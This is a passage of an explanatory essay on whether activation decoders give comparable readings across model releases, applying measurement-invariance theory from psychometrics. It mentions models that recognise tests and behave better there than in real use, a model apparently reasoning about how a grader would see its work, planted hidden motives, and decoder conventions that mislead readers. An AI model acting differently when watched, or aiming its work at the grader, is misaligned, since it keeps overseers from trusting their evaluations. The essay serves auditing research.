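# Whether natural-language activation decoders measure the same construct across model versions

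## How a decoder turns activations into words

A natural-language activation decoder is a language model that takes the activations (internal numbers) of another language model, called the target model, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary words. Researchers have built such decoders since about 2024, largely because a language model can hold information that never appears in its output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that one kind of decoder, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), is now common in pre-release model audits. In one of the paper's examples, NLAs found episodes from the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to be thinking about how a grader would see its work, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

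Suppose an auditor runs the same 200 test scenarios on two successive releases of a model, and the decoder's text mentions a suspicion of being tested in 10% of scenarios on the old release and 25% on the new one. (The numbers are invented.) The new release may suspect tests more often, which would be bad news, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in real use. The increase could also come from the decoder. It may have been trained on the old release, and the new release may arrange its activations a little differently, so that a pattern the decoder used to describe as "a coding exercise" is now described as "a coding test". To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs to know something about how the decoder produces its text.

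### One reading, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in a mid-sized model such as Llama-3.1-8B) and revises that list layer by layer. These lists are the model's activations. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the revision at layer $\ell$ as two sums:

$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell}$$

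The attention block (MSA) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block then works on each token's list separately. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which the decoders discussed here read from. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this adding gives the layers a shared format. If they are right, that would explain why the model can still produce sensible output when someone inserts a list from a late layer into an early one.

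Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on narrower data. This changes the model's weights, which determine what each layer adds, so the same prompt produces somewhat different activations afterwards. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. An engineer can switch the adapter on or off, which matters for how some decoders are trained.

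*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete example. An activation oracle (AO) is a decoder that learns from labelled examples to answer arbitrary questions about activations. The target model is a copy of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, fine-tuned to play a Taboo game in which it gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The researchers prompt it with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and it deflects. They copy the activations it produced along the way from a layer halfway up, at either one token or all of them. Then they write a prompt for the decoder that contains the layer number, one placeholder token (an ordinary question mark) for each copied activation, and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

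While the decoder processes that prompt, the software rescales the copied activation to match the size of the decoder's own activations and adds it to them at each placeholder, just after the second layer. (Other decoders overwrite the placeholder instead.) The decoder then generates an answer one token at a time, like any language model. Scoring is simple here because the researchers know the secret word and can check for it in the answer. Since the decoder never receives the target's prompt as text, its answer has to come from the injected activation, the wording of the question, or its own tendencies.

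Scoring takes more work when nobody knows the right answer. To measure whether a model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pick 50 random tokens from the model's response and have an NLA describe the activation at each. Another language model grades every description, and the whole transcript counts as aware if the grader finds awareness of a test in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time, though they acknowledge that the any-of-50 rule is arbitrary. A figure like "25% of transcripts" therefore depends on the target model, the decoder, the grader and the counting rule.

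*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reading of this kind in terms of nine settings. Four specify the activation: the input text, the token position, the model and the layer. The other five specify what happens to it: the decoder, its prompt, the position in that prompt, the layer where the activation is inserted, and any transformation applied before insertion. A new model version nominally changes only the model setting. The other eight can keep the same values but have different effects, because layer 24 of a new release may not hold the same information as layer 24 of the old one.

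### From borrowed models to trained ones

The decoders of early 2024 were not trained on activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched a hidden state from one prompt into another prompt that asked the model to describe it. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", their method first produced descriptions of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and only at later layers of Alexander, so a reader could see how the model's interpretation of the phrase changed across layers. Chen and colleagues used a similar method, in which the prompt asks for a summary of a message and the activation replaces five placeholder tokens where the message would be. On descriptions of small text-game worlds, their readings recovered 60% to 80% of the information about the state of objects, about as well as a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) fitted on 100 labelled examples.

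An untrained decoder, though, has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the copy that was supposed to describe activations produced nonsense. Ghandeharioun and colleagues raise a different concern, which training does not remove. The computation after the patch can add information that the activation did not contain, so a fluent description can come partly from the decoder.

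Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, dealt with the unusual input by fine-tuning the decoder on it. They created situations where the answer was known in advance. For example, they gave the target model a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, recorded its activations during a conversation, and trained the decoder to answer questions about the assistant's tone. Their dataset held 16,732 such items. The decoder began as a copy of the target, and they inserted activations from the target's layer 15 into the decoder's layer 0.

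AOs are the same idea with far more data. Karvonen and colleagues train on one million examples of three types:

- 64,000 questions about hidden instructions, from the dataset of Pan and colleagues;
- 336,000 yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, for instance whether a review is positive or a statement true;
- 600,000 exercises in which the decoder predicts the text just before or just after the activation.

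A third of the activations come from 25% of the way up the target model, a third from 50% and a third from 75%. All of them come from the base model, which here means the model on which the decoder trains, not its later fine-tunes or successors. Training takes only about ten hours on one H100 processor for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. Two decoders can both be "activation oracles" and still differ in most of the settings that shape their answers. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the team retrained all of the decoder's weights instead of an adapter, overwrote the placeholder instead of adding to it, and used a single middle layer.

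NLAs drop the labelled questions. An NLA consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, usually a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. The bet is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must have captured what was in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the reconstruction error

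$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ the reconstructor, and the averages run over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. They first scale every activation to length one, so only its direction counts.

Training has two phases. In the first, a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The second phase is reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction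 more likely, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from the verbalizer's descriptions.

The summaries used for the warm start are one language model's guesses about what is happening inside another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases. The style of the summaries persists through all the later training. Some of their vocabulary probably persists too, though this is an inference that nobody has measured. If so, a developer who switches to a newer summariser for the next release changes the decoder's language before reinforcement learning begins.

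The usual measure of an NLA's quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.50 and the NLA leaves 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

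FVE is a weak measure for comparing decoders across models. Its denominator depends on how widely a given model's activations spread at a given layer, so equal FVEs for two releases need not mean equal errors. A higher FVE also doesn't reliably mean a more informative decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were. Training budgets differed, however, and the researchers caution against treating the three as a controlled comparison. Bazzani and Mossing found that, within a single training run, descriptions became worse at revealing how a model solves maths problems or which period a book dates from, while reconstruction kept improving. Training length is therefore another way two decoders with the same name can differ.

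### What ties a decoder to one model

Most decoders begin as a copy of the model they will read. For AOs on open models, Karvonen and colleagues keep one set of weights in memory, switching the adapter off to produce the target's activations and on to train the decoder. The verbalizer and reconstructor of an NLA also begin as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer whose activations it has to rebuild. This helps because the copy already contains the weights that produced the activations. A new release has different weights, so the decoder loses some of this advantage, and nobody knows in advance how much.

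The training activations also tie a decoder to its base model, because the decoder learns what a given direction in activation space means from examples that all come from that model. Karvonen and colleagues also observe that their AOs, which never learned to express uncertainty, often answer even when confidence is low. So when a new release produces an unfamiliar activation, the auditor is more likely to get a normal-looking sentence than a warning.

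Each NLA is also normally restricted to a single layer, which in the Claude models is about two-thirds of the way up. The two NLAs that Anthropic trained for public use on the website Neuronpedia read layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). AOs are instead trained on three layers, with the layer number given in the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once, but it reconstructs only layer 24.

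A decoder can be a different model from the one whose activations it decodes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B decoder for the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to a different family and has longer activations (4,096 numbers rather than 2,560). A trained adapter converts each activation into 64 artificial tokens that the decoder can take in. The decoder therefore does not need to share weights with Llama, but the adapter still depends on the particular models whose activations it was trained on.

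An auditor who receives a new release can reuse the old decoder or train a new one. Auditors usually reuse the old one for fine-tuned copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy than the original, and that training a verbalizer for every copy would take more resources than the audit. Anthropic stresses in a summary of the AO work that the oracles in all the tests were trained only on the original model and still answered questions about fine-tuned ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tunes of the same model, but add that they did not study this carefully.

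A new decoder fits the new release better, but it makes comparison with earlier releases harder. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Haiku 3.5 with a deliberately planted hidden motive, they initialized the NLA from that same model, as they would with a production model. The NLA's initial weights therefore already carried traces of the planted material. This is useful for finding a hidden motive, but it makes it harder to tell whether the motive is stronger than in the last release, because the decoder has changed along with the model.

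### A changed state or a changed mapping

A reading has two steps. Let $s$ be the state the auditor cares about, such as how strongly the target model represents that it is being tested. The target encodes $s$, along with everything else about the context $c$, in an activation $h = E(s, c)$. The decoder then turns the activation into words, $w = D(h)$. The auditor wants to know $s$ but sees only $w = D(E(s, c))$, which depends on both the encoding and the decoding.

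A new release can change $s$. For example, the new model may recognise safety tests more often because its training data contained many descriptions of them. The rise from 10% to 25% would then reflect a real change in the model.

A new release can also change the mapping without changing $s$. If the auditor trains a new decoder, $D$ differs. Reusing the old decoder keeps $D$ the same, but this holds only half of the instrument constant. The new release has a different $E$, so the mapping may still have changed.

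The model and the mapping can change at the same time, and this is probably normal for a full new release. Of the 15 extra points, 5 might come from the model and 10 from the mapping. The two changes can also offset each other. If the model becomes more suspicious but the decoder gets worse at detecting suspicion, the auditor might report 10% both times and conclude that nothing changed.

A decoder's answer can also include its own inferences. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that encodes several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An AO that receives those clues might draw the conclusion itself. If the next release encodes one of the clues slightly more sharply, the AO may start to answer "Irish", even though neither release encodes the user's nationality.

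Reconstruction scores cannot show which of these has happened. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a thought experiment. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "test" and "deployment" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. The reconstructions and the FVE are unchanged, but a person who takes the text literally would mistake tests for deployment and deployment for tests. Nobody expects a swap that crude in practice, but Denamganaï found private conventions between verbalizer and reconstructor in one of two released NLAs, the one for Gemma-3-12B, and they made its text harder for an outside reader to use.

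Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their awareness figures to compare evaluations or conditions, not as absolute measurements. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. This advice is sensible for comparing two sets of prompts on one model with one decoder, because any distortion from the mapping should be roughly the same for both. The distortion may differ between two releases, so a comparison between them is only as reliable as the evidence that the mapping stayed the same.

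## What it means for two readings to measure the same thing

Psychologists know this problem from questionnaires. The PANAS, a common mood questionnaire, counts shame and guilt as negative feelings. But people in collectivistic cultures see both somewhat positively, as part of self-reflection and self-improvement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance*. The same guilt score can therefore go with different moods in two countries. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, calls the missing property measurement invariance.

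Some of the vocabulary psychologists use for measurement carries over to decoders. A construct is the unobserved property that someone uses a reading to measure, such as how strongly the target model represents that it is in a test. An item is one fixed pairing of an input to the target model with a question to the decoder, scored in a fixed way. Where psychologists compare groups of people, an auditor compares conditions, each of which is one combination of model version, layer, decoder and injection recipe (where and how the activation enters the decoder).

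### Meredith's definition

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Write $X$ for the reading, $\eta$ for the level of the construct and $g$ for the condition. The reading is invariant if

$$F(x \mid \eta, g) = F(x \mid \eta)$$

for every $x$, $\eta$ and $g$, where $F$ is the probability that the reading is $x$ or lower. In words, someone who already knows the level of the construct learns nothing more about the likely reading from hearing which condition it came from.

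The equation requires that a run of the old release and a run of the new one, with equally strong suspicion, have the same chance of producing each possible reading. If the new release really is more suspicious of tests, it should still get higher readings. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) warns against confusing this requirement with equal readings.

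Invariance always depends on how the cases are grouped. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is split by age. Likewise, a decoder could be invariant between two releases overall but not on, say, Chinese prompts. Meredith also rules out groups formed from the scores themselves. An auditor who compares only the transcripts that the decoder flagged is using such groups, and the flagged set will contain too many runs in which random error pushed the reading up. Meredith considers invariance an enormously useful idealization, but one that nobody can conclusively establish in practice.

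### Four levels

Comparing whole distributions is hard, so researchers usually work with a linear model. For item $i$ in condition $g$,

$$X_{ig} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

The intercept $\tau$ is the average reading when the construct is at zero. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the reading changes when the construct increases by one unit. The term $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the reading, and it averages to zero. For a decoder, $X$ might be the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". Each level of invariance adds one requirement to the level before it.

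| Level | What has to match across conditions | What an auditor may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items reflect the same construct | No numbers yet |
| Metric (or weak) | Also the loadings | How the construct varies with something else, such as a feature of the prompt |
| Scalar (or strong) | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variance of the error | Decisions about single cases, such as which transcripts cross a threshold |

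To test for these levels, researchers fit the model to all groups at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each group and then with equal ones, and check how much worse the fit becomes. Leitgöb and colleagues report a common rule of thumb under which researchers accept the stricter model if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than about 0.01. The procedure needs several items per construct, so it can't be used if the decoder is asked only one question about each construct.

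Configural invariance fails when items that varied together on one release no longer do so on another. Suppose an auditor asks the decoder three questions about the same scenario: whether the situation is real, who will read the answer, and whether the user is an evaluator. On the old release, the answers rise and fall together from run to run. On the new release, answers to the question about readers vary independently of the other two, perhaps because the model now represents its users in more detail. An average of the three then measures something different on each release.

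The difference between metric and scalar invariance is easier to see with numbers (all invented). One decoder reads two releases, A and B, and its average reading is

$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 0.80\,\eta \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.25 + 0.80\,\eta$$

The loadings match but the intercepts don't, so this reading has metric but not scalar invariance. At $\eta = 0.3$, the average reading is 0.34 on A and 0.49 on B. The dashboard therefore shows a rise of 15 points even though the model's suspicion is the same. An auditor who used A's line to interpret B's 0.49 would conclude that suspicion had risen from 0.30 to about 0.49.

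Metric invariance still allows some comparisons. Suppose the auditor adds a line to each scenario saying that the conversation is an evaluation, and $\eta$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in both releases. The reading rises by 0.16 in both, from 0.34 to 0.50 on A and from 0.49 to 0.65 on B, because the intercepts cancel. But in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) say the literature often misses that equal loadings are not enough if the other variable also affects the items directly. The added line could affect the reading directly here. If B's activations represent the word "evaluation" more clearly than A's, the decoder may repeat the word whether or not B believes it is being evaluated.

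Strict invariance matters when the auditor counts cases above a threshold. Suppose both releases have A's line and $\eta = 0.3$ in every run, so both average 0.34. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on A and 0.20 on B. If the auditor flags every run with a reading above 0.60, that will be about 0.5% of A's runs and about 10% of B's. Meredith considers strict invariance essential for people who use tests to make decisions, because if a hiring test is noisier for one group, equally qualified applicants have different chances of getting the job. Even strict invariance checks only means and variances, which is less than his definition requires.

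An auditor may also want to compare one transcript from each release. Scalar invariance guarantees that the same state gives the same expected reading, but the auditor starts from the reading and wants the state. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that the guarantee does not run in this direction. Under scalar invariance, two cases with the same total score differ in their expected level of the construct by

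$$\Delta = \kappa\,(1-\omega_B) + (\omega_B - \omega_A)\,C$$

where $\kappa$ is how far B's average level lies above A's, $\omega$ is the reliability of the score in each group (the share of its variance that comes from the construct), and $C$ is how far the score lies from A's average, converted to the scale of the construct. If B's average is half a standard deviation higher and the reliability is 0.7 in both, $\Delta$ is 0.15 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.9 it is only 0.05. The reason is that a noisy reading is weak evidence, so the best guess about a single transcript stays close to the average of the release it came from.

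### Yes/no answers

Many decoder readings are not continuous. The answer is yes or no, or a grader marks a description as mentioning a test or not. For such items Meredith assumes a continuous response underneath, with the answer "yes" whenever it reaches a cut-off $c$. If the error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \eta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau + \lambda\eta - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

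where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error is now inside the formula for the average, so a change in $\sigma$ alone changes the share of yes answers. Meredith asserts (he calls it fairly obvious and gives no proof) that the same curve holds in every group only if the underlying response is strictly invariant. Scalar invariance, which is enough for comparing averages of continuous readings, is not enough here.

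A cut-off can also greatly enlarge a shift in the intercept. With the original lines for A and B, a cut-off of 0.5 and an error of 0.10, the decoder outputs "yes" at $\eta = 0.3$ in about 5% of A's runs and 46% of B's. At $\eta = 0.9$ it outputs "yes" almost always on both. The same 15-point shift in the intercept therefore produces a gap of about 41 points in the borderline case and almost none in the clear one, so its apparent size depends on which scenarios the auditor chose.

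The counting rule could also turn a very small change in the decoder's vocabulary into a large change in the headline number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions mentions awareness of a test. If the descriptions were independent, an increase in the share that mention it from about 2 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000 would raise the share of transcripts counted from 10% to 25%. Descriptions from one transcript are not independent, so the exact figures will differ.

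### Why more readings do not settle it

In the example, $\eta$ was known. A real auditor sees only 0.34 and 0.49. Perhaps the intercept rose by 0.15. Perhaps the intercept stayed at 0.10 and suspicion rose by 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19. Both explanations predict the same readings, and extra items don't help if they all move in step:

$$\tau_i + \lambda_i(\eta + \delta) = (\tau_i + \lambda_i\delta) + \lambda_i\eta$$

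On the left, the construct has risen by $\delta$. On the right, the construct is unchanged and every intercept has risen by $\lambda_i\delta$. The two sides are equal for every item, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of this kind of data. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The loadings have a similar problem, since doubling the spread of the construct has the same effect on the data as doubling every loading.

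Researchers can make readings comparable across conditions by holding something fixed, usually a set of anchor items assumed, or shown by other means, to behave the same in all conditions. The anchor items put the conditions on one scale, so the other items' intercepts and loadings can differ between conditions. This is called partial invariance. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993), which compares mood ratings from Minnesota and China, treats full or partial invariance as the basis for a common scale across groups.

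Partial invariance is only as good as the choice of anchors, and the readings alone may not determine that choice. Suppose four items each have a loading of 0.80, and between releases three rise by 0.15 while the fourth stays the same. A researcher who prefers the explanation with the fewest exceptions will conclude that suspicion rose by 0.19 and the fourth item drifted downwards. One who gives all four items equal weight will conclude that suspicion rose by 0.14. One who has independent evidence that the fourth item is the stable one will conclude that suspicion did not rise and the other three items drifted. These conclusions rest on different assumptions about how drift is distributed over items. Assuming that most items are stable is a poor choice for decoders, because retraining one could easily shift most of its answers together.

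Robitzsch and Lüdtke point out that invariance tests on questionnaires can find items that behave differently from the rest, but typically cannot find a systematic effect such as a tendency to agree with everything. A decoder that now answers "yes" more readily has this kind of tendency, so it could pass a test of scalar invariance even though its readings show a rise in suspicion that never happened.

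### Where the comparison with people strains

A person's vocabulary stays roughly the same throughout a vocabulary test, but a language model's suspicion that it is being tested can change with each prompt. The auditor therefore has to decide whether $\eta$ refers to the model's state during one run or to the release's general tendency to suspect tests. If it refers to the state during one run, the items should be different questions about the same activations. If it refers to the general tendency, the auditor needs many prompts, and the choice of prompts is part of the construct's definition.

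It is also unclear what replaces the group of people. Factor analysis, the usual method for fitting the linear model, estimates loadings from how answers vary together across many test-takers, but one release is a single test-taker. An auditor can produce more cases by sampling responses repeatedly or making lightly fine-tuned copies, but these are not a random sample from a population of models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) list this among the open problems of AI evaluation in *Position*. Researchers do not agree whether a model is an individual or a population. A representative sample is also hard to define, because many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard descend from very few pre-trained ones.

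The standard model also assumes that, once the construct is accounted for, the remaining variation in one item is unrelated to that in another. In an audit, all 200 scenarios go through one target model and one decoder. If the decoder has become more likely to use the word "test" than "exercise", this will affect its readings throughout. A confidence interval for the difference between two releases will be too narrow if it treats the scenarios as 200 independent pieces of evidence, though it may still be valid for estimating how the decoder would read more scenarios of the same kind.

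The construct also might not exist in both versions. Sühr and colleagues compare giving human psychological tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but there is no pulse. Two releases of one model are much more alike than a person and a robot arm, so this is less of a worry for most constructs. Still, a small early model might represent "this looks like an exam question" without representing, as a later one might, that somebody is evaluating it. A decoder could use the word "test" for both representations. Meredith's equation would then be neither true nor false of the pair, because one version has no level of the construct to compare.

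### Does a comparison need invariance?

Psychometricians disagree about how much measurement invariance matters. The mainstream position is that it matters a great deal. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, hold that researchers must show a scale is invariant before comparisons across groups or time points are meaningful and unbiased. Wu, Li and Zumbo go further and treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs.

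Experiments give this side some support. In *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024), some participants filled in a questionnaire about the meaning of life, and others filled in one about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense concept. Treating the two as the same measurement severely violated invariance. In two further experiments, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of matrix puzzle. Their puzzle scores were then anomalously high for their intelligence, and the invariance tests detected this. That gives some hope of detecting a new release that has simply learned to talk about evaluations. But the puzzle experiments also included other intelligence tests, which the video did not teach participants to solve, and those presumably supplied the fixed point for comparison. A change that affected every measure alike would have produced no anomaly to detect.

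Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that, contrary to the usual interpretation, a failed invariance test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. In surveys with closed-ended answer scales, they argue, differences in group averages are a main source of non-invariance for arithmetic reasons. When nearly everyone in a country picks the top answer, there is little variation left for items to share. They also find that non-invariance does not disturb how a construct relates to other variables, which they consider the better check.

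This arithmetic applies to decoders whose readings are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The invented line for B goes above 1 once $\eta$ passes 0.94, so a real reading would have to flatten before then. If a new release suspects it is being tested in nearly every context, most of its readings will fall in that flat range, and the loadings will look smaller although the decoder works as before.

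Two replies object to the alternative check, which tests a measure by its links to other variables. Meuleman and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), argue that this check already assumes that the measure is comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) state their objection in their title, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel's side repeats its claim that non-invariance is an artefact of closed-ended scales and offers a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration.

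The replies' argument is stronger in the case of decoders, at least for comparing levels. A constant offset of 0.15 in release B's readings leaves every correlation within B unchanged. If high readings predict that B will behave better than usual, they will still do so, but the comparison with A will be off by 0.15. Auditors could instead check whether average readings follow some outside criterion across releases, as survey researchers do across dozens of countries, but few auditors have dozens of releases.

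Robitzsch and Lüdtke object more fundamentally that the "true differences" methodologists want a comparison to reflect are differences in a latent variable, which has to come from the same readings. If some items rise more than others between groups, researchers can report the average rise, just as a medical trial reports an average effect although patients respond differently. Dropping the items that behave differently changes what the scale measures. With more than two groups, partial invariance can also mean comparing each pair of groups on a different set of items, which they see as itself a threat to validity. They would accept a model with equal intercepts across groups, knowing that it is wrong, and add the disagreement between items to the stated uncertainty. They still ask for some kind of equivalence between items, such as a sound translation, but want researchers to argue for it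 on substantive grounds.

This is good advice when drift is uneven. If a decoder's readings on 20 questions rise by between 5 and 25 points, the auditor should report that spread rather than delete questions to hide it. The advice helps less when the whole set of readings has shifted. But researchers can directly change a language model's internal state, which they can't do with a survey respondent. A "true difference" in the target model can therefore be defined independently of the readings. Sühr and colleagues count such direct interventions among the advantages that machine learning has over psychology.

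The disagreement may stem partly from different purposes. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, where the aim is to remove irrelevant differences between groups. A researcher who studies cultures may be interested in the differences that the test treats as bias. An auditor could be in either position. Someone studying how two releases represent evaluations would want to know that B blends "test" and "exam question", and would not want a procedure that removes that difference. Someone deciding whether B passes a limit set for A needs the two readings to be on one scale. A failed invariance test won't tell them which situation they are in, because the standard procedure does not show why invariance fails, as *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) points out.

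### Proposals for AI

Sühr and colleagues apply Meredith's definition to AI tests and conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance even between language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its average considerably, but it would be absurd to say its general intelligence had risen as much. Two models with different fine-tuning can therefore get the same score for different reasons. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for ranking models and object only to treating the scores as measurements of a trait.

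Mechanistic Validity makes the most explicit proposal for interpretability. It offers a framework for judging claims about how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, and deals mostly with circuits (small sets of components that carry out a task) and scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces what the full model does. It adopts the configural, metric and scalar levels, and requires at least metric invariance for valid comparison across models. By the usual standard, this is too lenient for comparing average scores. Leitgöb and colleagues require scalar invariance for that, for the reason releases A and B illustrate.

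Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* tests the idea by checking whether a metric ranks circuits in the same order in different settings. It proposes treating a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance, one between 0.7 and 0.9 as good enough for comparing ranks only, and anything lower as a violation. It also proposes further investigation if more than 20% of items show differential item functioning, meaning they give different results in two groups at the same level of the construct. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and nobody has calibrated them for decoders. A more basic weakness is that the rank test can't detect a constant shift in the readings. On A and B it would give a correlation of 1, since adding 0.15 to every reading leaves their order unchanged.

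Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires two checks before claiming that a mechanism generalises across architectures. A classifier trained on one model, such as GPT-2 Small, should do better than chance on another, and scores should not vary significantly between prompt templates (a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass). These are sensible minimum checks, but they don't establish invariance. A classifier can beat chance even when intercepts or loadings differ greatly between the models, and a study with few prompts can get a p-value above 0.05 because it has too little data to detect a difference.

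Because full invariance testing takes a lot of work, the framework also offers a simpler substitute, which is to score an untrained copy of each model and subtract that score from the trained model's. In the running example, this would work perfectly if the decoder gave 0.10 for an untrained A and 0.25 for an untrained B, because 0.24 would remain for both. But the decoder was not trained on activations from a random network, so its scores for them may have little to do with its intercept on the trained model. Ordinary prompts that give no hint of a test would probably make a better baseline. As with any anchor, the auditor would need separate evidence that the baseline is valid, in this case that neither release suspects a test on those prompts.

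## How equal accuracy can hide a change of meaning

Researchers usually judge a decoder by its accuracy on cases where they already know the answer. The decoders for an old release and a new one can both score 90% on these cases without their readings being interchangeable. Klein (2026) gives a short proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that this can happen even when both scores are perfect.

Let $T$ be 1 if the target model suspects a test and 0 if it doesn't. Let $N$ be a nuisance, meaning a property other than the construct that may also move the reading. Here, $N$ is 1 if the model registers that the prompt has the layout of an exam question. Now take two scores, with $\alpha$ somewhere between 0 and 1:

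$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N$$

A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Under $s_2$, every positive case scores at least 1 and every negative case scores at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. So $s_2$ ranks all positives above all negatives, as $s_1$ does, and both have an AUROC of 1. But only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and $T$ stays the same. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a new release registers an exam layout in 50% of prompts instead of 20%, the average of $s_2$ rises by 0.15 with no change in suspicion, which could produce the 15-point gap between releases A and B.

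Real decoders make mistakes, which makes it even easier for equal accuracy to hide a change of meaning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $T$ and $N$ agree on 90 of 100 labelled scenarios. Decoder A reads $T$ with a 10% random error rate, and decoder B reads only $N$.

| Correct answers | All 100 scenarios | The 90 where $T$ and $N$ agree | The 10 where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder A | 90 | 81 | 9 |
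| Decoder B | 90 | 90 | 0 |

An auditor most needs to get the ten scenarios in the last column right, because in them the model takes an exam-like prompt for real or suspects that an ordinary one is a test. An auditor who switched from A to B between releases would see no change in accuracy. If the new release then became suspicious of ordinary-looking prompts too, B would miss the change.

### How much equally accurate probes differ

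Klein also measured the size of the problem in practice, using linear probes rather than decoders. The study has four settings, each with a target and a nuisance. For restaurant reviews, the target is sentiment about the service and the nuisance is sentiment about the food. For short biographies, the target is occupation (surgeon or nurse) and the nuisance is gender. The other two settings use Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation words or first-person wording as the nuisance.

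Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes for each setting and each of two models, varying the layer and fitting method. In the main condition, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. That is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

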